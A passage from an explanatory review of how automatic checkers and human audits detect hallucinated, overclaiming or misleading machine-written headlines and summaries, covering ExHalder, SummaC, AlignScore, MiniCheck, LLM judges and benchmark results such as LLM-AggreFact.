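Shen and colleagues tested ExHalder, versions of it with parts removed, and simpler methods on 731 pairs. Precision, recall and F1 refer to hallucinated headlines, and all scores are percentages.

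| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on hand-made features | 57.3 | 28.7 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| XGBoost on hand-made features | 60.2 | 42.4 | 60.7 | 49.9 |
| BERT, a small language model | 73.5 | 71.4 | 31.4 | 43.6 |
| T5 alone | 82.4 | 76.3 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| ExHalder without entailment data | 82.1 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| ExHalder without explanations | 83.2 | 80.0 | 64.7 | 71.5 |
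| ExHalder without hinted classifier | 84.1 | 82.1 | 65.7 | 73.0 |
| ExHalder | 84.5 | 82.6 | 67.2 | 74.1 |

The top two rows are the closest thing to a test of the older headline methods on machine-written headlines. SVM and XGBoost are standard classifiers, and here they used text lengths, counts of shared words and spelling similarity, much like the features that worked well in FNC-1. The scores imply that about 67% of the test headlines were supported, so approving every headline would have been more accurate than using either classifier. A headline generator uses words from its article whether or not it gets the story right, so shared words are weak evidence that a headline is supported.

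ExHalder improves on plain T5 mostly in precision. Its recall is 67.2%, barely above T5's 66.9%. Shen and colleagues stress recall because readers see every misleading headline that the detector misses. The entailment data and the explanations mainly reduced false alarms, which is useful, but ExHalder still missed a third of the misleading headlines.

Real headlines would also contain fewer errors than the test set if hallucinations are as infrequent as the researchers say. ExHalder flagged about 7% of supported headlines, a rate calculated from the table. If 100 of 10,000 headlines were unsupported, it would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag about 690 others, so fewer than one in ten flags would be right.

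Some of the raters' labels appear to be wrong. NHNet wrote "SpaceX delays launch of Starlink satellites" for an article about a delay to Starlink's stock market listing. The raters accepted the headline, but ExHalder correctly rejected it because it left out the listing.

Another headline read "Lockdown at 16 hotspots in Thane till March 31". ExHalder rejected it because it found no support for the date. Shen and colleagues count this as a mistake, since the article includes the phrase "till March end". But according to the article, the local authority had dropped its plan to lock down 16 hotspots and would restrict only certain floors or wings of buildings. The headline describes the abandoned plan, so ExHalder's verdict looks right even though its reason was wrong.

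The explanations need checking too. For the headline "Kyle takes his own life in Hollyoaks", which the raters had rejected without comment, the explainer produced "Kyle is in a car crash so he doesn't take his own life". The quoted part of the article mentions a car crash that Kyle caused and a storyline about suicide, but doesn't state whether he dies. The explainer had received the verdict in advance, and the justification it generated is itself an overclaim. Shen and colleagues suggest that future versions should require the article to entail the explanation.

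Without any headline training, ExHalder averaged 82.9% accuracy on four datasets of summaries and two of fact-checking claims, while two earlier methods averaged 77.2%. One of these, a T5 model trained on a single entailment collection, beat ExHalder on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, by 90.2% to 88.3%. The researchers used labelled development data to set the cut-off between the two verdicts, so ExHalder wasn't tested entirely without examples from the new tasks.

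One of these summaries described Dover as "the uk's busiest port", and ExHalder flagged this on the grounds that Dover was one of the busiest. The Express headline about air pollution contains the same error. A checker trained on entailment can catch this kind of error, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from one example how often it does.

### More languages and other generators

The 2024 dataset with the seven types of fault has 11,469 pairs in English, Spanish, German, French and Portuguese, again with headlines from NHNet. Annotators with journalism training first labelled each pair supported, neutral or contradicted, then marked every specific fault they saw. The first two annotators agreed on the main label for 74.3% of pairs. Two more people reviewed each pair they disagreed on, and the researchers kept only pairs with a majority verdict.

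A headline can have several faults, so the researchers used example-F1, a measure that gives partial credit. For each headline, they computed 2|*R* ∩ *P*| / (|*R*| + |*P*|), where *R* is the set of labels from the annotators and *P* is the set from the model. If a headline both adds a detail and leaves out an important one, a model that finds only the added detail gets 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. The example-F1 is the average over all headlines.

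The best model was mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion parameters, trained on entailment data and the annotators' explanations. Its example-F1 was 0.675, and its accuracy on the three main labels was 74.3%. The weakest model had an accuracy of 63.7% and a weighted F1 of 49.57%. A program that called every headline supported would get exactly these scores if 63.7% of the headlines were supported. The best model therefore seems to be only about 11 points more accurate than such a program.

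General-purpose language models did worse. GPT-4 reached 65.9% after seeing one example per main label, and the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 reached 67.0% with five. When all of PaLM 2's examples were in English, it labeled 81% of the English headlines correctly but only 51% to 63% of those in the other languages. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

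Part of the difficulty comes from the labels. The dataset counts a headline that reports a rumour as fact as a contradiction, but under the usual entailment labelling it would more likely be neutral, since the rumour may turn out to be true. Merging the two labels into a single "unsupported" label would either raise accuracy or leave it unchanged.

NHNet dates from 2020, and its short headlines are unlike what a current language model writes. *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* includes a small test of whether the detector works on headlines from other generators. The researchers picked 25 test examples at random and had PaLM 2 and GPT-4 write a new headline for each article with the same label or faults as the original. They checked the new headlines by hand and reworded any that did not fit their label. The best mT5 model classified 64% of these headlines correctly,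 with an example-F1 of 0.59.

The test is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the detector generalises "to some extent". It gave 16 right answers out of 25 (64%), so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Approving every headline in a random sample from this test set would also be expected to score about 64%. The faults were also deliberate, and a model told to put a wrong number into a headline may produce a more obvious error than one that gets a number wrong while trying to be accurate.

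### Matching headlines to articles

An Italian project used a matching classifier on headlines from several language models, which is closer to the incongruence detectors of the earlier research. Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, describe a task called GATTINA, in which models write headlines for science news. The data are 30,461 articles with their original headlines from two Italian outlets, Ansa Scienza and Galileo. The researchers trained a classifier to tell coherent pairs of headlines and articles from incoherent ones, and used it to score how well each generated headline belonged to its article. The average scores were close together:

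- Llama 3.1 70B: 0.686
- Llama 3.1 8B: 0.683
- Minerva 7B: 0.654
- Anita 8B: 0.615

Two professional journalists then reviewed a small sample. One headline from Llama 3.1 8B translates as "The hidden map of the pandemic: true cause of the spread of coronavirus discovered". Galileo's own headline said that superspreading events played a key role. The journalists called the generated one dishonest and clickbait, and pointed out that the article contained no claim about a "true cause". Llama 3.1 70B's headline for an article about double-digit growth in Italian biotechnology said that the future was already here but Italy risked being left behind.

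Those two headlines came from the two models with the highest match scores. Anita had the lowest score, yet the journalists preferred its headline about seismic waves from the Turkish earthquake reaching Antarctica to the one the news agency published. The scores are averages for each model, so the classifier may have scored the pandemic headline low. But it was trained to recognise incoherent pairs, and this headline and its article are both about how the coronavirus spread.

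Matching can also penalise headlines that claim nothing false. Anita wrote the headline "The journey of the blades, a thread that binds the past" for a story about obsidian that travelled to the Arctic by sledge 9,000 years ago. The journalists liked "blades" but thought the rest might be too cryptic. A classifier could reasonably give such a headline a low match score, although vagueness is nearly the opposite of an overclaim. A low score is therefore a reason to check a headline, but a high one mostly confirms that it is about the right story.

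The journalists also noticed two habits that would make overclaims more likely. The models' headlines used more definite phrasing than the newsrooms' did, leaving less room for doubt, and included more details, each of which the article has to support. The phrasing was not always definite, though. Llama 3.1 70B wrote that the gene-editing technique Crispr "could" increase the risk of tumours, and the journalists preferred this to the original headline, which had hedged the same claim with "perhaps".

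### Omission and tone

The Comcast headline misleads by omission. *What's Left Unsaid?*, the 2026 work on news previews, measures this fault in the most detail, although newsrooms, not machines, wrote its headlines. Its benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. In the test set, 67% of the misleading previews misled because they left out background or conditions.

Language models that can process images often missed these omissions even when they had the full article. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters flagged only 42% of the misleading previews, and the version with 235 billion flagged 76%. A version of the small model that reasons before it answers flagged 71%, but precision fell from 89% to 69% because it treated harmless differences as misleading. After the researchers trained the small model to compare the impressions that a preview and its article give, it flagged 88%, with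 a precision of 84%.

These figures probably overstate performance, because the data excludes many of the borderline cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labeled the previews, and the researchers discarded every preview on which the two disagreed. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the remaining labels.

The work also shows why a detector should give reasons. The researchers had models rewrite misleading headlines by adding at most three words, enough to produce "Comcast to increase internet fees for heavy users". With a good explanation of what was missing, their trained model corrected about 95% of the headlines. When it had to find the problem by itself, it corrected 75%. With only the verdict "misleading", the success rate was 17%.

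A headline's tone can also affect how misleading a model rates it. In the November 2026 experiment by Zhou and Zhang, replacing an objective headline with one that used a negative verb raised four Chinese models' ratings of how misleading it was by 0.33 to 1.06 points on a five-point scale. The higher ratings may be correct, because a harsher verb can make a headline more misleading, and the ratings of 20 human participants rose by 0.76 for the same change. Ratings of the event's severity are a cleaner test of bias, because the event is equally severe however the headline describes it. Giving the models the article reduced the bias in their severity ratings, but the experiment doesn't establish a similar reduction for misleadingness.

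All four models rated a flat, passive restatement as less misleading than even the objective headline. This could be a problem for machine-written titles, which often overclaim in a calm tone. Nothing in the tone of "Comcast to increase internet fees" would lead a reader to suspect it or a model to flag it.

### Human audits

Broadcasters have measured AI news output without automatic detectors. In a BBC study that Owen (2025) describes, journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The assistants had access to the BBC's website and were told to use its articles where possible. Journalists who knew the topics judged the answers for accuracy, impartiality and how they represented the BBC's reporting, and found significant issues in 51% and factual errors in 19%. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) also reports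 that 91% of the answers had some inaccuracy, bias or misrepresentation, and that the share with errors in the use of BBC sources ranged from 15% for ChatGPT to 34% for Gemini.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 organisations in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. According to DW, one of the participants, the criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context, appropriate editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. EBU (2025) reported significant issues in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. In the full report, EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared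 with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

These error rates are for whole answers, not titles. The reviewers counted any answer with at least one significant issue, so longer answers had more chances to fail. The largest category, sourcing, includes missing and incorrect attributions. Headlines usually have no attributions, and a detector that compares a claim with one article would not detect that an assistant had credited the claim to the wrong outlet.

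Some of the BBC's examples would be much easier for a program to detect than others. Gemini said that the National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit, when it recommends vaping as one way to quit. An entailment checker with the right article should catch that contradiction. When asked whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent, Gemini answered that it was up to each individual to decide, and left out her convictions for murder. A sentence-by-sentence comparison would probably miss that misleading omission.

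ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of the Hamas leadership in December 2024, five months after his assassination. A checker using an article from before his death could have found the claim fully supported, so the checker would also need to identify which article was current. The audit also found that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited. These errors are the easiest of the audit's findings to detect automatically, because a program can find most of them by searching the article for the quoted words.

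## How does an entailment checker decide whether a sentence is supported?

An entailment checker usually breaks a summary into pieces and looks for evidence for each piece. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the summary into sentences, or into smaller claims that each state one fact.
2. Choose the evidence for each claim, which may be the whole source text, a passage or a single sentence.
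3. Score each pair of evidence and claim, usually with the probability that the evidence entails the claim.
4. Combine the scores into one score for the whole summary.
5. Compare that score with a threshold, often 0.5, and call the summary supported if the score is higher.

The checker can miss an overclaim at any of these steps. Researchers have worked mostly on the second and third, by changing how much of the source text the model receives at once and which examples it trains on.

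### FactCC's artificial errors

Training a checker takes many reliably labelled summaries, which are expensive. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried using crowd workers, but the workers disagreed too often for their labels to be useful. The researchers labelled about 1,400 examples themselves for development and testing, and used rules to generate the training data.

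Each training example started with a random sentence from a news article, treated as a one-sentence summary. Translating the sentence into another language and back produced more correct examples, since this usually rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Swapping a name, number or pronoun for another, or adding or removing "not", produced incorrect ones. One of these swaps turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Repeating or deleting random words was meant to make the checker tolerate clumsy machine writing.

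The resulting checker, FactCC, is a version of the language model BERT that compares each summary sentence with the whole article. Kryściński and colleagues chose the whole article because a pronoun may refer to someone named several sentences earlier, and a summary sentence may combine several parts of the source. On real summaries, BERT trained on ordinary entailment data did barely better than chance, while FactCC did far better.

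But FactCC learned only from the kinds of error that the rules could produce. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) calls such data "entity-centric" because most of the changes affect names and noun phrases. No rule turned "reported" into "confirms", "office workers" into "people" or a correlation into a cause. The correct examples were only copies and paraphrases of single sentences. This suited the summarisers of 2019, which mostly paraphrased one sentence at a time. But titles often depart far from the source's wording, and according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), FactCC fails on summaries that do this.

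### SummaC's matrix of sentence pairs

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor performance of ordinary entailment models on summaries to premises that were too long. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them entire articles. In one example, a model gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of being entailed by its source, although the last sentence was unsupported. When the researchers compared that sentence with each source sentence separately, its highest score was 0.04.

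SummaC therefore scores every summary sentence against every source sentence. Suppose someone summarises the diary study of office workers in two sentences, and an entailment model gives these made-up scores:

| Source sentence | "120 office workers kept a diary for four weeks" | "Walking at lunch lengthened their sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| For four weeks, 120 office workers kept a diary. | 0.95 | 0.20 |
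| Those who walked at lunch reported 11 minutes more sleep a night than those who did not. | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The researchers could not rule out other causes. | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The simpler version of SummaC assumes that one supporting sentence is enough, so it keeps only the highest score in each column, here 0.95 and 0.30. It then takes the mean, (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes, although its second sentence presents a correlation as a cause and would have failed by itself.

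Longer summaries make this worse. Adding three sentences that each score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.82, but the causal claim is still wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would catch the short summary but not the long one.

An alternative is to use the lowest sentence score, here 0.30, so that one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary. This fits the definition of a faithful summary better, but the more sentences a faithful summary has, the more likely the checker is to reject it by mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects one supported sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 41% of faithful five-sentence summaries. Laban and colleagues tried both rules and got better results with the mean.

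Part of the mean's advantage may come from errors in the human labels. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used five language models to judge each sentence of summaries that had only one human label for the whole summary. The human labels correlated better with the mean of the sentence verdicts than with the minimum for all five models on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two. The researchers then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. An annotator reread 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful.

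People who label a whole summary apparently let some bad sentences pass if the rest is good. A checker that averages sentence scores makes the same mistake, and it is rated as more accurate because its results match those people's labels. Anyone looking for overclaims should therefore examine each sentence's score rather than the summary's overall score.

SummaC's best-match rule can also fail when the evidence for a claim is spread over more than one source sentence. For example, the diary study supports the claim "Office workers who walked at lunch reported more sleep". The first source sentence establishes that the participants were office workers, and the second that those who walked reported more sleep, but neither entails the whole claim. The claim could easily get the same scores as the causal sentence, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. The checker would then raise a false alarm, and the scores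 alone would not distinguish the supported claim from the overclaim.

Laban and colleagues recognised this problem, which they call "sentence fusion", but their more elaborate version of SummaC doesn't solve it. That version sorts all of a summary sentence's scores into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin, so a single extreme score matters less. The entailment model still receives only one source sentence at a time, and weighting the separate scores can't fully make up for that.

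Splitting the source also mattered less with a better-trained entailment model. A model trained on one standard collection improved greatly when it was given single sentences instead of whole articles. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, did equally well with sentences and whole articles under the simple rule.

### AlignScore's chunks

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses longer premises and much more training data. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe how it works in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. It divides the source text into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each summary sentence against every chunk. It then takes the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. The whole diary study fits into one chunk, so the model would receive "office workers" and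 "walked at lunch" together.

AlignScore's training data consisted of 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase. Many of the examples were poor. For instance, a program had generated wrong answers to questions for use as unsupported claims, but some of those answers were actually correct. Wang and colleagues removed four datasets, filtered out these correct answers and trained a new checker on about a tenth as many examples. It was more accurate than AlignScore. They also added examples with altered names and numbers, because AlignScore had missed some obvious changes of this kind.

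AlignScore averages its sentence scores, so a summary with one unsupported sentence can still score high. It can also miss a connection between facts that fall into different chunks of the source.

### MiniCheck's paired evidence

A model that receives two sentences together doesn't necessarily combine them. *MiniCheck* (2024) addresses this with training examples that a model can only get right by doing so. The researchers generated them as follows:

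1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all of these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version of the document with one sentence missing. If a further check finds that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the claim becomes an unsupported example.

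In the diary study, the first two source sentences form such a pair for the claim that office workers who walked reported more sleep. Without the first sentence, nothing shows that the walkers were office workers. The same claim can therefore be supported by one document and unsupported by another, so a model can't learn the answer from the claim's wording. In FactCC's negative examples, by contrast, the claim itself was altered and sometimes sounded odd.

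The researchers generated more examples from real articles. They had GPT-4 summarise each third of an article in one sentence, then deleted the source sentences one at a time to see which deletions left the summary unsupported.

MiniCheck combines about 14,000 new training examples with 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment collection. Its best checker, which has 770 million parameters, was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 on the paper's own benchmark. Running the whole test of 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. MiniCheck compares a claim with each available document, keeps the highest score and applies a fixed threshold of 0.5. Laban and colleagues had tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, which a user without labelled examples cannot do.

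### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. A user puts the source text, the claim and instructions into a prompt, and the model returns a verdict or a number. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked the model to return 1 if a sentence was faithful and 0 if it was not. They also computed a finer score from the probabilities the model gave to the two digits, *p*(1) / (*p*(0) + *p*(1)).

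The instructions can name the faults to check for. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to consider whether a summary misrepresents certainty or "overgeneralizes, narrows, or distorts scope". The model then gives scores from 0 to 10 with a short justification for each. These instructions cover two kinds of overclaim that FactCC's rules left out, though the model may still miss them.

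General-purpose models also contain a lot of world knowledge, which can interfere with judging whether a source supports a claim. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on claims from Wikipedia, some paired with documents altered to support a false version of the claim. The model scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with genuine documents and in 3.1% with altered documents, where the unsupported claim was true and the supported one false.

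That is still rare, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then. But in news, a judge that had learned from later reports that Luke Littler won the darts final might mark the false alert about him as supported, although the BBC's story covered only the semi-final.

### Smaller claims

An unsupported claim is easy to miss in a long sentence, just as an unsupported sentence is in a long summary. *MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about airline delays, in which an expert accepted the airlines' excuse about the weather but rejected the one about labour problems. The one-sentence summary says that some airlines say they can't control things like the weather and labour problems, but experts disagree. Splitting that sentence gives four claims, and only "Experts disagree that factors like weather are beyond airlines' control" is unsupported. If every claim must pass, the sentence fails,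 and an editor can see which claim is responsible.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a program did not split a claim with several parts, the checker tended to accept the claim on evidence for only some of those parts.

Even so, splitting claims often doesn't help. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, it barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, made some smaller checkers better and others worse, and multiplied the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect depends on how finely a program splits the claims, with no consistent gain across checkers.

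Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, think the reason is the evidence supplied with each claim. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the relevant passages in news articles for each one. A language model then judged whether the rumours were true. When it received each small claim with its own evidence and the annotators' verdict on it, its F1 rose from 0.564 to 0.627. When the researchers repeated the full set of evidence after every small claim, the F1 was 0.587, not a significant improvement.

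Those gains depended on having the correct verdicts. With matched evidence but no verdicts, F1 fell to 0.549, lower than without any splitting. A working checker has to produce the verdicts itself, so the improvement to 0.627 is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. The task also differed, since deciding whether rumours are true is related to checking faithfulness but not the same.

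Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an overclaim. A program might divide "Lunchtime walks added 11 minutes to office workers' reported sleep" into two claims, that office workers walked at lunch and that those who walked reported 11 more minutes of sleep. The study supports both, but the split leaves out the claim that the walks caused the difference, which a careful program would add as a third. Added details and wrong numbers are easy to isolate because they appear in particular words, but cause, certainty and scope often depend on how the parts of a sentence fit together.

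### Retrieval from long sources

Scientific papers and court judgments are too long for many checkers. In the collections used in *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023), biomedical articles averaged 124 sentences and papers from physics and similar fields averaged 249. Earlier checkers usually cut off whatever didn't fit. *LongDocFACTScore* instead searches the whole document for the passages most relevant to each summary sentence.

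A program first turns every sentence into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence it finds the *K* source sentences with the most similar embeddings, and extends each by *w* neighbouring sentences on either side to make a window. Bishop and colleagues used *K* = 3 and *w* = 1, so each window had three sentences. The score of a summary *S* with *m* sentences is:

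score(*S*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxₖ *M*(*s*ⱼ, *d*ⱼₖ)

Here *s*ⱼ is the *j*th summary sentence, *d*ⱼₖ is the *k*th window retrieved for it, and *M* is the score from the user's chosen checker. As in SummaC, each sentence gets its highest score over the windows, and the summary's score is the mean of its sentence scores.

This method assumes that the passages most similar to the claim are the relevant ones, which is a poor assumption for caveats. Suppose the diary study were a 200-sentence paper, with "The researchers could not rule out other causes" near the end. For the claim "Walking at lunch lengthened office workers' sleep", the program would retrieve sentences about walking and sleep. The caveat mentions neither, so the program would probably miss it. The checker would then compare the causal claim with the result alone, so the claim would look better supported than it is.

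Even if a window includes the caveat, the claim might still get a high score, because the window containing the result would score it higher and the formula keeps only the highest score. A caveat can lower the final score only if it is in the same window as the finding it qualifies. The same is true of SummaC's sentences and AlignScore's chunks, because every best-match rule uses only the best-supporting passage and ignores those that count against the claim.

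Human labels may not reveal that a checker has missed a caveat. Bishop and colleagues gave their expert annotators only the two snippets most similar to each summary sentence and asked whether the sentence followed from them. A caveat elsewhere in the paper could not affect the labels, so a checker that missed it could still agree perfectly with the experts. Annotators for LongEval, another dataset in the same study, had the entire article.

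Wider windows make it more likely that a finding and its caveat will appear together, but they can also change the scores a great deal. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) widened the windows from one sentence to five. For the same summaries of legal judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64, while the simpler SummaC's rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. With a threshold of 0.5, AlignScore's average would go from failing to passing, but there were no human labels to show which window gave the best verdicts.

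### Titles

A title usually makes a single claim, so averaging over sentences is no longer a problem. Choosing the evidence becomes harder, however, because the title may summarize an entire document. Mujahid and colleagues measured each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences of its source. For legal judgments and science fiction stories, broad sentences, which resembled much of the source, tended to get lower scores. The researchers think this happens because the evidence for a broad claim is scattered, but without human labels, we can't rule out that the broad sentences were less well supported. For answers based on several computer science papers, many checkers gave broad sentences higher scores, perhaps because several papers made the same point.

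A sentence-by-sentence checker could rank the titles for the diary study wrongly. The supported title was "Office workers who walked at lunch reported 11 minutes more sleep, but the cause is unclear". It needs all three source sentences, so no single one entails it and its best score would probably be low. The overgeneralised title "People who walk at lunch report more sleep" could easily score higher, because it closely resembles the second source sentence, which refers to the participants only as "those who walked at lunch".

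Giving the checker the whole study at once would remove that difficulty, because the premise would then contain all the evidence for the supported title. The premise would also show that the participants were office workers, but whether the checker rejected "people" as too broad would depend on what it had learned about scope.

Titles also leave out words that checkers rely on. "Netanyahu arrested" is easy to expand to "Netanyahu has been arrested". But a title such as "Lunchtime walks and better sleep in office workers" has no verb and makes no definite claim until someone adds one. The study roughly supports the title if the added words are "are associated with", but "lead to" would make it an overclaim. The Express headline "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer" is similarly ambiguous, because a program that expands it into a full sentence could insert either "a" or "the" before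 "leading". The program's choice of words may therefore determine whether the checker classifies the title as supported.

Automatic rewriting does not always help. *MiniCheck* reports that checkers were no more accurate after GPT-4 rewrote sentences to make sense out of context, for instance by replacing pronouns with names. Those sentences already had verbs, which many titles lack, so the result is weak evidence about titles. When Wang and colleagues prepared training data for their version of AlignScore, they used a program to merge questions and answers into statements, but its sentences were so poor that simply joining the two texts worked better. For titles, the safest approach is probably to add as few words as possible and, if there are two natural readings, to check both.

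### Clinical-trial summaries

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) applied an entailment checker to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trial records for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients and the organisations that pay for treatment. The models had instructions to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data.

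The checker was a small entailment model based on the language model DeBERTa. Williams used the whole trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. One score was the share of a summary's sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. Another, which Williams used as the main measure, was the mean probability. With the same probabilities, the two-sentence summary of the diary study would have a share of 0.5 and a mean of 0.625. The mean probability averaged 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini.

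The low scores may be partly due to the checker, though at face value they mean that the records supported very little of what the models wrote. Laban and colleagues had found that long premises could make entailment models unreliable, and sentences in these summaries probably often combined several fields of the record. Even a faithful sentence, such as "The record does not report side effects", could score badly because no passage of the record states it.

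One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, so the models added material that was not in the records. The mean entailment score correlated at 0.30 with the annotator's overall ratings (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). Its correlation with the ratings for unsupported claims was −0.06, so in this sample the checker did not help find the most common fault.

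An entailment model should give a low score to a plausible invented claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts, because such a claim is neutral. Williams suggests that it can get a normal score because it does not contradict the record. The result is therefore evidence against this model and how it was used, but not necessarily against entailment as a standard. Although the sample was small, it makes a strong positive correlation unlikely, since the true value is probably between about −0.33 and 0.22.

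Williams also tried to make the summaries more faithful by adding ten related research abstracts to each prompt. The mean entailment score rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 0.013, or about one more sentence in 77. Both changes were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), but a comparison of 1,800 pairs of summaries can detect very small differences. Since the scores did not track the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims, the higher scores don't show that the new summaries contained fewer of them.

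## How accurate are the checkers, and what do the benchmarks measure?

A checker's accuracy depends heavily on the benchmark. With the same instructions, GPT-4o scored 85% on one collection of summaries and less than 63% on another, where guessing would score 50%. The collections differ in which models wrote the summaries, who labelled them and how the researchers chose the examples. Some labels are also wrong. Where overclaims are rare, even a fairly accurate checker raises more false alarms than correct ones.

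### Older and newer summaries

Laban and colleagues released a collection of labelled summaries with SummaC, and other researchers later built a similar one called AggreFact. Both combine existing datasets and convert their labels to a common format. Most of the summaries came from models older than ChatGPT, such as versions of T5, BART and PEGASUS trained specifically to summarise.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, caution that newer models may make subtler errors. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to answer from.) They compared checkers on part of AggreFact and on three benchmarks with newer summaries. These are some of their results for checkers that judged each summary as a whole, in balanced accuracy (%):

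| Benchmark | Who wrote the summaries | GPT-4o as judge | Bespoke-MiniCheck | HHEM-2.1-Open | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | T5, BART, PEGASUS | 80.4 | 79.9 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| RAGTruth | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral | 85.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| TofuEval (meetings) | GPT-3.5 and other early chat models | 81.6 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 57.4 |
| FaithBench | Ten models from 2024 or earlier | 62.5 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 50.3 |

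Bespoke-MiniCheck is a larger successor to the original MiniCheck models. HHEM-2.1-Open is a small checker from Vectara, a company that sells AI tools to businesses.

The four checkers score within eight points of each other on AggreFact but are spread over 32 points on RAGTruth. AlignScore is barely better than guessing on RAGTruth, while GPT-4o scores higher there than on AggreFact's older summaries. A good score on older summaries is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work on a current model's output, although newer summaries are evidently not harder for every checker. HHEM's 64.4% on RAGTruth is particularly poor given that its training data included examples from that benchmark.

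### LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark in *MiniCheck*, combines ten datasets with about 13,000 test claims. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. Language models wrote nearly all the claims, either in summaries of news, meetings and interviews or in answers to questions. One dataset has human-written sentences from Wikipedia, paired with the sources they cite. The researchers left out datasets with planted errors, so the mistakes are ones that models made on their own.

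Contradictions are rare in this benchmark, so a checker mostly has to notice when a document doesn't settle a claim. This makes the benchmark more relevant to overclaims than most. However, its labels don't separate invented names from causal overclaims, so a checker could score well on average and still do poorly on one of them.

The benchmark's score is the average balanced accuracy over all the datasets. In 2024 GPT-4 scored 75.3% and the best of the original MiniCheck models scored 74.7%. According to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*, the company's own model leads the public leaderboard with 77.4%. That score isn't strictly comparable with the 2024 ones because the maintainers added a dataset after the original paper, as LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains.

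General-purpose models have since done better on what appear to be parts of the same benchmark. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank* (2026), a page on a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a macro-averaged F1 of 87.6 for GPT-5 on claims about meetings, compared with 77.8 for MiniCheck. On claims about interviews, Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* (2026) ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet first with 85.4 and GPT-5 fourth with 80.2, and lists MiniCheck at 74.3. Both sets of results are from January 2026, and the strongest current models would probably score higher. The best checker for one kind of text may not be the best for another, even when the task looks the same.

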